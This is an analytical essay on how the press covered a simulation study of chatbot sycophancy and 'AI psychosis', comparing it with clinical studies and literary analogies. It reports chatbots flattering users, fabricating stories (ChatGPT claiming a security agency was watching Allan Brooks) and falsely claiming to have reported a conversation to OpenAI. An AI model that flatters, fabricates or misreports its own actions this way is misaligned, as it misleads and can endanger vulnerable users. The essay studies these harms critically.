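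The full story also fits the simulation less well than the short version does. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him that his discovery was real. In the simulation, a sycophantic bot would have responded to a user's doubt with facts that supported the doubt. Brooks may have asked in a way that invited reassurance, but the newspaper's account also offers another explanation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compared chatbots to improvising actors who keep building on the scene they are in. On that view, ChatGPT kept reassuring Brooks because the conversation was already about a historic breakthrough.

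ChatGPT also invented parts of the story, claiming to have cracked the encryption and telling Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him. When he realized that it had been encouraging his delusions, it said it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this was false. ChatGPT's agreement was an important reason Brooks kept going, but the simulation has no equivalent of a chatbot inventing a story like this.

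Brooks recovered with the help of Google's Gemini, which put the chance that his theory was true at "approaching 0%". The simulated user in the paper never gets an outside opinion like this.

### The 12 hospitalized patients

Toor's thread cited 12 hospitalized patients of Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who has said that AI was "not the only thing at play" in their cases. Some had recently lost a job, used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder, and many were stressed, isolated and sleeping badly in the days before their symptoms got worse. Their common factor was long, immersive use of a chatbot. Presented without these details and next to an alleged mathematical proof, the number of patients looked like clinical confirmation.

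IBTimes UK's article on the paper described psychiatrists' reports more cautiously. It gave no number and added that such cases "often involve other risk factors as well". In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre, another UCSF psychiatrist, similarly considers troubling cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, though he believes they also occur in people without any. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by Pierre and colleagues to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories, which could help separate the chatbot's influence from other factors.

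Much better numbers appeared in October 2026, after both rounds of press coverage. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched mental health patients' notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes to find those whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use.

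*'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports that the researchers found 28 such patients out of 215,712, or about one in 7,700. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. The researchers classified the other seven as patients who had developed a harmful story with the chatbot or had delusions about the AI itself.

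Lee points out that the true number is probably higher, because chatbot use appears in the records only if someone asks about it and writes down the answer. The study also doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the deterioration. Its figures are compatible with Sakata's, since a psychiatrist who treats hospital patients sees people who are more seriously ill, but they show how misleading his figure is without the number of patients it came from.

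The study's most useful result for doctors may be that 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. Dolan (2026) put this result in the headline of *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. Among 17 patients who used chatbots only for everyday purposes, 18% were in their first episode. The groups are small, and doctors may question new patients more closely about what preceded their illness, so the real difference could be smaller.

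### What the label covers

Hudon and Stip (2025) use the term "AI psychosis" in the journal *JMIR Mental Health* but call it "strictly" a descriptive label. According to the McGill article, it is not a recognized diagnosis "yet", and researchers have criticized the term for implying that AI causes the psychosis, which nobody has shown, and for drawing attention away from other harms, such as emotional dependence and mood disorders. Alternatives include "digital adverse event" and "technological folie à deux", after the French name for a delusion that two people share.

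Psychosis is also a broader condition than most of the reported cases show, usually involving delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a review of 17 media-reported cases by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues, who found clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. The people typically believed that they had discovered a hidden truth about reality, that the AI was conscious or divine, or that they had a romantic bond with it. Since news stories may leave out symptoms, some of these people may have had other signs of psychosis.

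Press definitions have tended to be even broader. Michigan Public (2026) reports that people use "AI delusions" and "spirals" for unhealthy attachments and mental health crises as well as breaks with reality. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Dupré (2026) includes suicidal spirals under "AI psychosis", although people can become suicidal without losing touch with reality.

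| Source | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* | AI psychosis | Worsening symptoms with chatbot use in patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder |
| Dupré | AI psychosis | Delusional, paranoid or suicidal spirals after long chatbot conversations |
| Michigan Public | AI delusions, spirals | Unhealthy attachments, breaks with reality or mental health crises |
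| Chandra and colleagues, on real people | AI psychosis, delusional spiraling | Dangerous confidence in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations |
| Chandra and colleagues, in the simulation | Catastrophic delusional spiral | 99% confidence in the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question |

Brooks fits both press definitions, but the Vanderbilt researchers would probably not have counted him if his records had contained only his therapist's opinion. The simulated user fits only the last definition in the table.

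### Vulnerable people and a healthy simulated user

Most clinicians who discuss these cases describe a chatbot acting on an existing vulnerability. The McGill article explains this with the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when a predisposed person is under too much stress. The head of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical center takes the same view in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, comparing the chatbot to other possible triggers, such as a strong drug, a breakup or a death in the family. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

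In June 2026, psychiatrists from Britain and Germany proposed a more detailed account of the chatbot's role, which they call an "amplification spiral". Chatbots tend to copy a user's way of speaking, tailor replies to that user and avoid contradicting them. The psychiatrists suggest that this combination can make a chatbot an active partner in building a delusion. Futurism's headline, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026), sounds more certain than the article, which presents the idea as a proposal. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, cautions that existing evidence can suggest such mechanisms but "cannot establish" that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

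The simulation includes only one of the three features in this proposal, sycophancy. It also leaves out the vulnerable person. The simulated user has no illness, takes no drugs, never loses sleep and starts out undecided. "Psychosis" is an awkward name for what happens to her because most readers will take it to mean the irrational thinking that the authors advise against blaming.

She isn't deluded in the psychiatric sense either, because a delusion persists despite contrary evidence and her belief doesn't. When she first reaches 99% confidence, twelve replies in a row for the true answer would return her to 50%. If she switched to an honest source instead, that would take about 60 facts on average, because two in five would still support the false answer. Her error is serious and may last a long time, but a reasonable person with a bad source could make it. Many people who believe something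 false because of a chatbot may be in the same position without being ill.

The simulation doesn't include mental illness, but it could still be relevant to people who are ill. The amplification hypothesis involves a similar feedback loop, and in the Vanderbilt study the most common pattern was a chatbot validating ideas that patients already had. But the simulation can't show how much stronger the effect would be in someone becoming manic, or whether a warning would help that person as much as it helps the informed user.

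### The case for the label

The term is useful despite these problems. People recognize what it describes in themselves or their relatives, and this can lead them to help. Michigan Public describes a man called James who contacted Brooks's support group after reading about it in the *New York Times* and now helps moderate it. The group has around 200 members. Brooks told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had spoken to who "knew exactly what I was talking about". A more cautious term, such as "AI-associated delusional ideation", would probably have reached fewer of these people.

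Researchers also use the label, so it is hard to blame journalists for adopting it. It appears in the titles of the Vanderbilt study and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), a *BJPsych Open* paper proposing that users' vulnerabilities interact with sycophancy and fabrication. The American Psychological Association's magazine put the term in quotation marks in *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026). An agreed name also makes it easier for doctors to ask about and record chatbot use, which would reduce the undercounting that Lee describes.

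Journalists who use the label "AI psychosis" can prevent most of the confusion by adding that it isn't a diagnosis. IBTimes UK did this well in its report on the simulation. Before describing the results, it told readers that delusional spiraling is not a clinical diagnosis and that AI psychosis is "not a formal medical condition". Edwards did the reverse in a Blaze Media essay that referred to "genuine psychosis".

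Even IBTimes UK did not clearly separate the simulation from the real cases. After describing the simulation, it wrote that "studies of real user cases", including news reporting, show that sustained affirmation can amplify unrealistic thinking. News reports can show that the affirmation came before the belief grew stronger, but not that the person would have been well without it.

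## King Lear, yes-men and mirrors as analogies

In the last paragraph of their paper, Chandra and colleagues suggest that their method could also help to explain flattery between people. They write that Shakespeare's King Lear is "flattered into madness", and that people often invoke the "yes-man effect" to explain why the very rich and powerful can seem detached from reality. Their third example is "co-rumination", in which two adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts. They modelled none of these cases and mention them only as subjects for later work.

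### Yes-men and co-rumination

For the yes-man effect, the authors cite *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) by the economist Canice Prendergast, which deals with companies that can't measure an employee's work directly. The manager judges a report partly by whether it agrees with the manager's own opinion. This is reasonable up to a point, because agreement is a sign of hard work. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the manager's opinion is right 70% of the time, and a diligent subordinate's research is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the diligent subordinate will agree with the manager 62% of the time, while a lazy one who guesses will agree only 50% of the time.

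But a subordinate who knows the manager's opinion can agree every time by repeating it. The company then gets an answer that is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. In Prendergast's model, subordinates have only a rough idea of what the manager thinks, so they slant their reports toward it, and they slant them further the more their pay depends on the manager's judgment. The company can make pay depend less on that judgment, but employees then have less reason to do the research at all.

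Something similar can happen when developers train chatbots on human feedback, because a person who can't check a reply may rate it by whether it matches what they already believe. The theory fits this training better than it fits the simulated conversation, where the bot flatters because the researchers programmed it to. Prendergast's manager also knows that subordinates slant their reports, so the manager learns less than from honest reports but needn't become certain of anything false. The informed user is in much the same position when she talks to a bot that always flatters, and her confidence stays near 50%.

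A deluded tycoon must therefore also have mistaken the yes-men's agreement for independent opinion. Not everyone makes that mistake. Chandra and colleagues quote a remark from earlier research that when a person always agrees with you, "you tend not to take them seriously". The full headline of Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), published seven months before the paper, called a chatbot a "digital yes-man", a label that may even make some readers wary.

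For co-rumination, the authors cite a 2002 study by the psychologist Amanda Rose, who gave questionnaires to 608 schoolchildren in grades three to nine. Children who often went over problems with a friend, speculated about them and dwelt on bad feelings reported closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The authors write that co-rumination leads to these symptoms, but a single round of questionnaires can't establish that one causes the other. In a 2007 study, Rose and colleagues followed children for six months and found that co-rumination predicted worsening symptoms in girls but not in boys.

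In co-rumination, the conversations that harm two friends also strengthen their bond. Real chatbot conversations are similar in this respect, but the simulation doesn't include this effect. Participants in the Cheng study likewise preferred the chatbot that supported them. The two friends also make each other worse, whereas in the simulation only the user has beliefs that can change.

### Lear in the press

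The Decoder gave the paper's closing passage its own section, headed "Flattery has always been a human problem - AI just scales it". The section follows the paper's examples in order, then adds that chatbots didn't invent this dynamic but "scale it to billions of users", a point that isn't in the paper. It supports this with Sam Altman's remark about 0.1% of a billion users, which the paper applies only to the risk left after the two remedies.

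The point about scale is reasonable, but chatbots also change who gets flattered. People mostly flatter those who can reward them, such as a king or the head of a company, while a chatbot will also flatter people who have no power.

The paper's abstract doesn't mention Lear, so a journalist who read only the abstract would have missed him. The Decoder is the only news outlet known to have repeated the line. *Your AI chatbot keeps agreeing with you* (2026), from the Indian news site ThePrint, names all four authors and retells the stories of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, but makes no literary comparison. In *Pesquisa do MIT explica psicose por inteligência artificial e riscos de chatbots*, published in the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo, Mafra (2026) compares the truthful flatterer to someone who picks one newspaper headline to support a claim and ignores the rest of the day's news.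 This comparison is less memorable than Lear but much closer to the simulation, whose authors also liken the bot's data to the day's headlines.

Khan (2026), an economist, used Lear to discuss chatbots before the press took up the paper. *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy*, Khan's blog post from 28 March, doesn't mention the simulation. Khan writes that Lear was "duped by the empty flatteries of his scheming daughters", which describes the play more accurately than Chandra and colleagues do, because flattery deceives Lear long before he goes mad.

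### Lear in the play

At the start of the play, Lear, an old king, plans to divide Britain among his three daughters. He asks which of them loves him most and promises her the largest share. Goneril and Regan praise him extravagantly and receive their land. Cordelia, his favourite, refuses to compete and says she loves him as a daughter should, no more and no less. Lear disinherits her, banishes the Earl of Kent for defending her, and gives her share to her sisters.

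So far the comparison works fairly well. Flattery leads Lear to a false belief about who loves him, and he acts on it disastrously, which is the danger the paper's 99% threshold represents. He also has no candid adviser when he most needs one, but that is because he sent away the two he had, whereas the simulated user never had any. Torres, who cut ties with his family, was more like Lear in this respect.

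The motives in King Lear are quite different from those in the simulation. Lear demands praise and rewards it with land, so Goneril and Regan flatter him. The simulated user isn't vain and offers no reward, and the bot's only objective is to agree with her latest remark. Lear's contest looks more like training on human feedback, because the most pleasing answer is rewarded.

Lear's madness comes later, and flattery contributes to it only indirectly, by persuading him to hand his kingdom to two daughters who then mistreat him. Once Goneril and Regan have power, they object to his hundred knights and keep reducing the number until Regan asks why he needs even one. Lear goes out into a storm, where he says his wits are beginning to turn. By then he knows that both daughters lied to him, so in the simulation's terms his delusion is over before the madness begins.

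A later scene supports the paper better. Lear, now mad and wearing wild flowers, complains that people flattered him "like a dog" and answered "ay" and "no" to suit whatever he said. He says he found them out when the thunder would not stop at his command. His complaint suggests years of the kind of agreement that the simulation models. But the storm gave Lear evidence that no flatterer had selected, which the simulated user lacks.

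*Hamlet* contains a closer match for the simulated bot. Hamlet tells the courtier Polonius that a cloud looks like a camel, then a weasel, then a whale, and Polonius agrees each time. Polonius is humouring a man he believes to be mad, but he backs the latest opinion just as the bot does. Hamlet and the informed user both recognize flattery because the flatterer agrees with incompatible statements. UNU recommends a similar test, in which readers ask a chatbot the same question twice, once in neutral wording and once in clearly biased wording, and see whether the answer changes.

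Recognizing flattery doesn't necessarily stop it. Khan quotes a line from *Julius Caesar* about a man who readily agrees when told he hates flatterers, though hearing this flatters him most. When Khan criticized Anthropic's chatbot Claude for agreeing too easily, its reply praised Khan's "astute observations".

### Mirrors

UNU compares the chatbot to "a mirror that reflects your beliefs back at you, slightly amplified". This is accurate on average for the naive user and a bot that always flatters and may fabricate. Suppose she is 60% sure of the false belief. She has a 60% chance of voicing it, and the bot's reply then raises her confidence to 69%. She has a 40% chance of voicing the opposite, and the reply then lowers her confidence to 50%. Her average confidence after the reply is 61.5%, slightly above the original 60%. UNU is wrong only in saying that this happens "every single time",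 since her confidence falls in four cases out of ten.

The user's confidence grows because she does not know she is looking in a mirror. If she did, she would learn nothing from it and her confidence would stay the same. The comparison fits the truthful flatterer less well, because it reports real facts from outside the conversation. Mafra's newspaper headline is a better analogy for that case.

UNU contrasts the mirror with a friend who will tell you what you don't want to hear, as Cordelia does with Lear. But Rose's research shows that friends don't always do this. Two friends who mainly confirm each other's worries may be no better a check on reality than a chatbot.

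Andrew Edwards's essay in Blaze Media uses the analogy of a hall of mirrors, where the result is "confusion and delusion". A hall of mirrors disorients people by showing them many conflicting images, whereas the simulated user hears the same answer more and more often and becomes surer of it. Edwards adds that people once credited experts at manipulating reflections with near-magical powers. This implies that someone decides what the visitor sees, but nobody in the simulation has that role.

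HRExaminer's *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall* applies the story of Snow White to the paper. It jokes that when the wicked queen asks who is the fairest of them all, a chatbot always answers, "You are, of course." In the fairy tale, however, the mirror truthfully tells the queen that Snow White is fairer, and she orders Snow White's death. Like Lear, she punishes someone else for an answer she didn't want. An honest chatbot could face a milder version of this problem if users who dislike its answers switch to a more agreeable one.

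HRExaminer, a site about human resources, is unreliable on the results. It reports that a spiral occurred "in every single model run" and that neither remedy worked at all.

### Vanity, motive and design

Lear is an odd example for authors who advise against blaming users, because his vanity is clearly part of his downfall. The Decoder puts slightly more of the responsibility on him by writing that he "lets himself be flattered into madness", though it reports the authors' advice accurately.

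The authors could answer that the simulated user has no vanity and still spirals, so vanity isn't necessary. That is a good reason not to assume that someone who has been through a spiral is vain, but it doesn't show that a liking for flattery plays no part in real cases. The paper quotes a remark from earlier research that a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". But wanting reassurance is common and needn't be vain. One person Axios interviewed said it was "no surprise that there's demand for flattery" when people online are at constant risk of being judged.

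Comparisons with human flatterers tend to suggest that the chatbot has a motive. Khan's main example is Uriah Heep, the clerk in Dickens's *David Copperfield* who pretends to be humble while he takes control of his employer's business. Mafra also introduces a motive by writing that the model shows how hard it is for the human brain to neutralize other people's agendas. The simulated bot has no agenda, and the simulation doesn't represent a brain.

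Other writers blame the design. UNU refers to "a single design flaw" in training that treats the user as always right, HRExaminer calls sycophancy "an architecture problem", and the Indian organization CyberPeace calls it "the original sin of modern AI". This is closest to the authors' view, though the evidence for it comes from research on how people rate chatbots' replies, not from the simulation.

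Prendergast's theory also supports an explanation based on design, because flattery results from how the company rewards reports it can't check, even though the manager isn't vain and the subordinates aren't wicked. According to HRExaminer, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly uses mathematics to argue that training chatbots harder to satisfy people's preferences makes them more sycophantic.

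If the comparison holds, a developer who fixed the design by ignoring users' approval would lose information about which replies are clear and useful, much as Prendergast's company loses its employees' effort. Rewarding correct answers to checkable questions would avoid part of this loss, but many people in delusional spirals ask about things that are hard to check, such as whether reality is a simulation.

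## The second round of coverage, from August 2026

Coverage of the simulation paper slowed after April but did not stop. The Indian organization CyberPeace had published an explanation of it by early July. Several more articles appeared in late August. The newsletter Ninzaverse had covered the paper by 25 August, and PPC Land, a trade site for online advertising, followed on 26 August. A search index gives the same date for the article by the Indian news site ThePrint. Writers in Mexico, Taiwan and Brazil covered the paper over the next three months.

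### No known trigger

The paper's publication history doesn't explain why coverage resumed in August. No conference or journal version is known, and PPC Land cited the first version of the preprint six months after it was posted. PPC Land's article opens with the February date and doesn't cite a newer event as the reason for returning to the paper.

PPC Land connects the paper to the European Union's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August, and to new guidelines on disclosing AI, which the IAB, an advertising industry body, published on 18 August. Either could have prompted an advertising reporter to write about chatbots, but ThePrint mentions neither. PPC Land also lists two American lawsuits over sycophancy, but they date from June, too early to explain a cluster of articles in late August. A widely shared post might explain why unrelated outlets chose the same week, as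 Nav Toor's thread on X partly explains the April coverage, but no such post is known. With so few articles, the cluster could also be a coincidence.

The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo published *MIT revela como chatbots levam usuários racionais ao delírio* (Mafra, 2026), a summary of its own earlier report, with a second headline for sharing on social media. The summary is dated 19 November, but the newspaper seems to have prepared it less than a week after PPC Land and ThePrint published their articles. The photograph's file name contains a time shortly after midnight on 1 September, and the summary's identifier in the newspaper's system encodes a time nine seconds later.

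Only the Taiwanese article has an obvious news event behind it. 張 (2026), in *2026迎合的算法AI如何將理性人推入妄想螺旋*, published on 13 October, begins with OpenAI's announcement that month of a ChatGPT model less prone to flattery. OpenAI reported that the model followed its safety policies 99% of the time in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. 張 then uses the simulation to argue that such improvements only patch a deeper problem.

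### PPC Land's two figures of 50%

PPC Land's headline includes the phrase "50% of simulated users", and it is the only known headline from either round to show that the users weren't real. The figure is correct for a naive user and a bot that flatters in every reply and can make things up. The headline leaves out those conditions, and no known chatbot flatters in every reply.

The subheading directly below also correctly reports that warned users stayed vulnerable at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50%. But this 50% is how often the bot flattered users, while the earlier 50% is how often users were deluded. A hurried reader could easily conclude that half of the warned users were deluded, when the rate for warned users never reached 1.5%.

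The range in the subheading also applies only to the bot that can fabricate. With a bot restricted to true facts, warned users spiral significantly more often than the baseline at every sycophancy rate from 20% upward. PPC Land reports this result further down, but someone who read only the subheading might think heavy flattery poses no risk to warned users.

The article gives the most complete account of the results in either round. It explains the control bot that fabricates at random, which The Decoder left out in April, and notes that the charts for warned and naive users have very different scales.

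However, one section heading, "Informing users helps, then stops helping," gets the effect of warnings backwards. In the simulation, warnings help most when flattery is constant, because the naive user is then in the most danger and the warned user most easily recognizes the pattern. At a sycophancy rate of 10%, there is much less danger for a warning to prevent.

PPC Land makes a smaller mistake about when the user reaches 99% confidence. It writes that a bot that flatters one time in ten makes it more likely that she "ends" the conversation at that level, but the researchers counted every conversation in which she reached it at any point. At this rate of flattery, even a user who is convinced of the false belief gets misleading replies only about 46% of the time, so her confidence tends to fall again. Many of the users counted as deluded at this rate would have been back below 99% after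 100 rounds.

### Advertising, disclosure and product defects

PPC Land adds a commercial argument to the April coverage. OpenAI had launched advertising in ChatGPT on 9 February, thirteen days before the authors posted the paper, at $60 per thousand views. By mid-April the price had fallen as low as $25, but the business had already passed $100 million in annualized revenue. PPC Land reasons that warmer and more agreeable conversations last longer and so have room for more advertisements, which gives a company that sells advertising a reason to tolerate flattery.

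This incentive is plausible. Chandra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people engage more with agreeable bots, and the Cheng study's results also suggested this. But PPC Land also writes that the model establishes that what benefits advertisers and what worries clinicians "are not separable at the mechanism level". The model can't establish this, because every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds however much the bot flatters, and nothing is sold during it. Nicholls and colleagues also found, in their test of five chatbots, that praise was not consistently associated with risk, so a chatbot might be pleasant to talk to without confirming a user's delusions.

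PPC Land's discussion of the AI Act is more convincing. Article 50 requires developers of interactive systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and PPC Land argues that this protects them less than a warning about flattery would. The paper doesn't test such a disclosure, so the claim that the result follows from "the model's own numbers" is wrong, but the reasoning holds. The naive user wrongly thinks the bot is impartial, and she could think so even if she knew it was a machine. The Cheng study offers some support, because labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't weaken the effect of its flattery.

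In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, citing an analysis of the chat logs from Allan Brooks's delusional spiral with ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who did the analysis, found agreement in 86% of the exchanges and flattery in 91%. The figures come from one man's conversations, which became famous because they went badly. Like the other measurements of agreement, they can't be used as a value for the paper's sycophancy rate.

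In the other case, a family's lawyers argued in San Francisco that training that makes a chatbot sycophantic is a product defect. The simulation could help such a case by showing how a chatbot's agreement might contribute to a false belief, but it would do little to prove that this happened to a particular person.

### An old paper presented as new

ThePrint calls the preprint "a new research paper", though it was six months old, and Ninzaverse calls it "a new study". A reader who remembered the April reports could have thought the August articles described a second study that confirmed the first, though the word "new" probably misled few readers about anything important.

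The evidence of harm was also out of date. ThePrint repeated the paper's figure of around 300 documented cases without noting that it dated from 2025. In October, 張 gave the same figure, along with the 14 deaths, as a worldwide count. A reader could conclude that the number of cases had hardly changed in a year, but the writers had taken the figure from the same source.

ThePrint is otherwise careful. Its subheading describes the method as "mathematical modelling and computer simulations", and the article gives the paper's title, all four authors and both universities. It doesn't claim proof or use the term "AI psychosis". Its headline, that researchers say a chatbot's constant agreement "could be a problem", is among the mildest of the year.

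ThePrint's article is restrained, but it leaves out a lot. It gives no figures for the results and doesn't mention the warned user. It never explains that the simulated user reasons perfectly, although that was the researchers' reason for building the model. The only hint is the phrase "Ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title. The article reports that preventing the bot from making false statements may not be enough, but not that doing so greatly reduces the risk. It gives more space to the stories of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks than to the simulation.

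Ninzaverse explains the idea with an invented example. A user tells a chatbot that her boss has been acting strangely and that she fears losing her job, and the chatbot agrees that she has reason to worry. She returns with more evidence, and it agrees again. This is easier to imagine than a hundred rounds of headlines about vaccines, but the woman in the example brings the evidence herself, whereas the user in the simulation offers only opinions and the bot supplies all the evidence. This difference matters for the remedies, because a bot restricted to true facts can't correct a user who has misread her boss's behaviour before the conversation begins.

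### Mexico, Taiwan and Brazil

In Mexico, *El peligro de usar a ChatGPT como tu terapeuta* (Vazquez, 2026) credited the research to specialists at MIT and the University of Michigan. Michigan is probably a mistake for Washington, since the rest of the description fits the Chandra paper. Dominguez's newsletter had made a similar mistake in April by naming Berkeley. The Mexican headline is about the danger of using ChatGPT as a therapist, but the Chandra paper mentions therapy only in passing, as one of the things for which people increasingly turn to chatbots.

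張 names the universities correctly but makes the boldest claims of the second round. The headline calls the paper MIT's ironclad mathematical proof, and the text describes sycophancy as a mathematical necessity, not a fixable bug. The paper doesn't argue this. In the paper, the sycophancy rate is a setting that the researchers could reduce to zero, and they recommend that developers tackle sycophancy directly.

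The article also claims that at a sycophancy rate of 0.8 a rational user is extremely likely to reach 99% confidence in a false belief within ten rounds. Under the paper's settings this can't happen, because the naive user needs at least twelve misleading replies to pass 99%. The error may come from one of the paper's charts, which shows ten sample conversations at a rate of 0.8, each 100 rounds long.

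張 follows the simulation with statistics on real harm from a review in *JMIR Mental Health*, which covered 71 news articles about 36 separate cases. According to 張, 57.4% of the cases with complete information on severity ended in suicide and 19.7% in psychiatric hospitalization. But no whole number of cases out of 36 or fewer gives 57.4%. The two percentages match 35 and 12 out of 61, so they almost certainly count news articles, and several articles can report the same death. Newspapers are also more likely to report a death than a recovery. The figures therefore describe what the press covered and don't show how delusional spirals usually end. 張 nevertheless presents the cases as real-world examples of the paper's structural risk.

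Mafra's article is more accurate than the summary that search engines and social networks display with it. The summary describes a "new study" showing how flattery can lead rational users to false beliefs and "surtos psicóticos reais" (real psychotic episodes). In the article, Mafra correctly dates the study to February and reports no psychotic episodes. He does claim that rational minds "lose contact with reality", but that phrase describes psychosis, and the study's simulated users only drew the wrong conclusion from selected evidence.

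Mafra correctly reports that warned users can more easily resist a bot that lies than one that selects true facts, a result that Asia Business Daily had misreported in April. Mafra also reports that a warning helps but doesn't remove the risk. Later, however, Mafra describes both warnings and truth filters as superficial corrections, while the authors call both valuable.

### Whether the reporting improved

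Five of the later articles can be compared with the eight from April:

| Date in 2026 | Article | Description of the method | Presents the paper as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 25 August | Ninzaverse | A mathematical proof, without an experiment on ChatGPT users | Yes |
| 26 August | PPC Land | A formal simulation | No |
| About 26 August | ThePrint | Mathematical modelling and computer simulations | Yes |
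| 13 October | 張 | A mathematical simulation of a perfectly rational user | No |
| 19 November | Mafra | A formal model | Only in the search summary |

The clearest improvement is in how the articles credit the paper. All five name the University of Washington, which only two of the eight did in April. None of the five treats the paper and the Cheng study as one, either. That is probably due more to timing than to greater care, because in April the Stanford study had just appeared in *Science* and both papers were in the news at once.

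All five also give some sign that the researchers did not simply observe people using ChatGPT, whereas three of the April articles gave none. Coverage of the remedies did not improve. Only PPC Land reported both clearly as partial successes, as only The Decoder had in April. The August articles dropped the comparison with King Lear, though PPC Land kept the paper's other two, with yes-men and with friends who dwell on each other's worries.

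Accurate reporting was no more common in the second round than in the first, although the extra months had made it easier. The best articles of the two rounds are about equal in quality, as are the worst. PPC Land gives more of the results than The Decoder, but The Decoder explained more clearly how little a yes-or-no question resembles a real belief. The October claims of mathematical necessity are as strong as any in Dominguez's newsletter, which appeared the day after Ethan Mollick publicly objected to such claims.

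By August, Nicholls and colleagues had shown that some chatbots mostly refused to confirm a delusion that others encouraged. This finding bears directly on whether the paper's simulation describes products on the market. Neither PPC Land nor ThePrint mentions the test, and neither quotes an interview with the MIT and University of Washington researchers or an outside expert's opinion of their paper.
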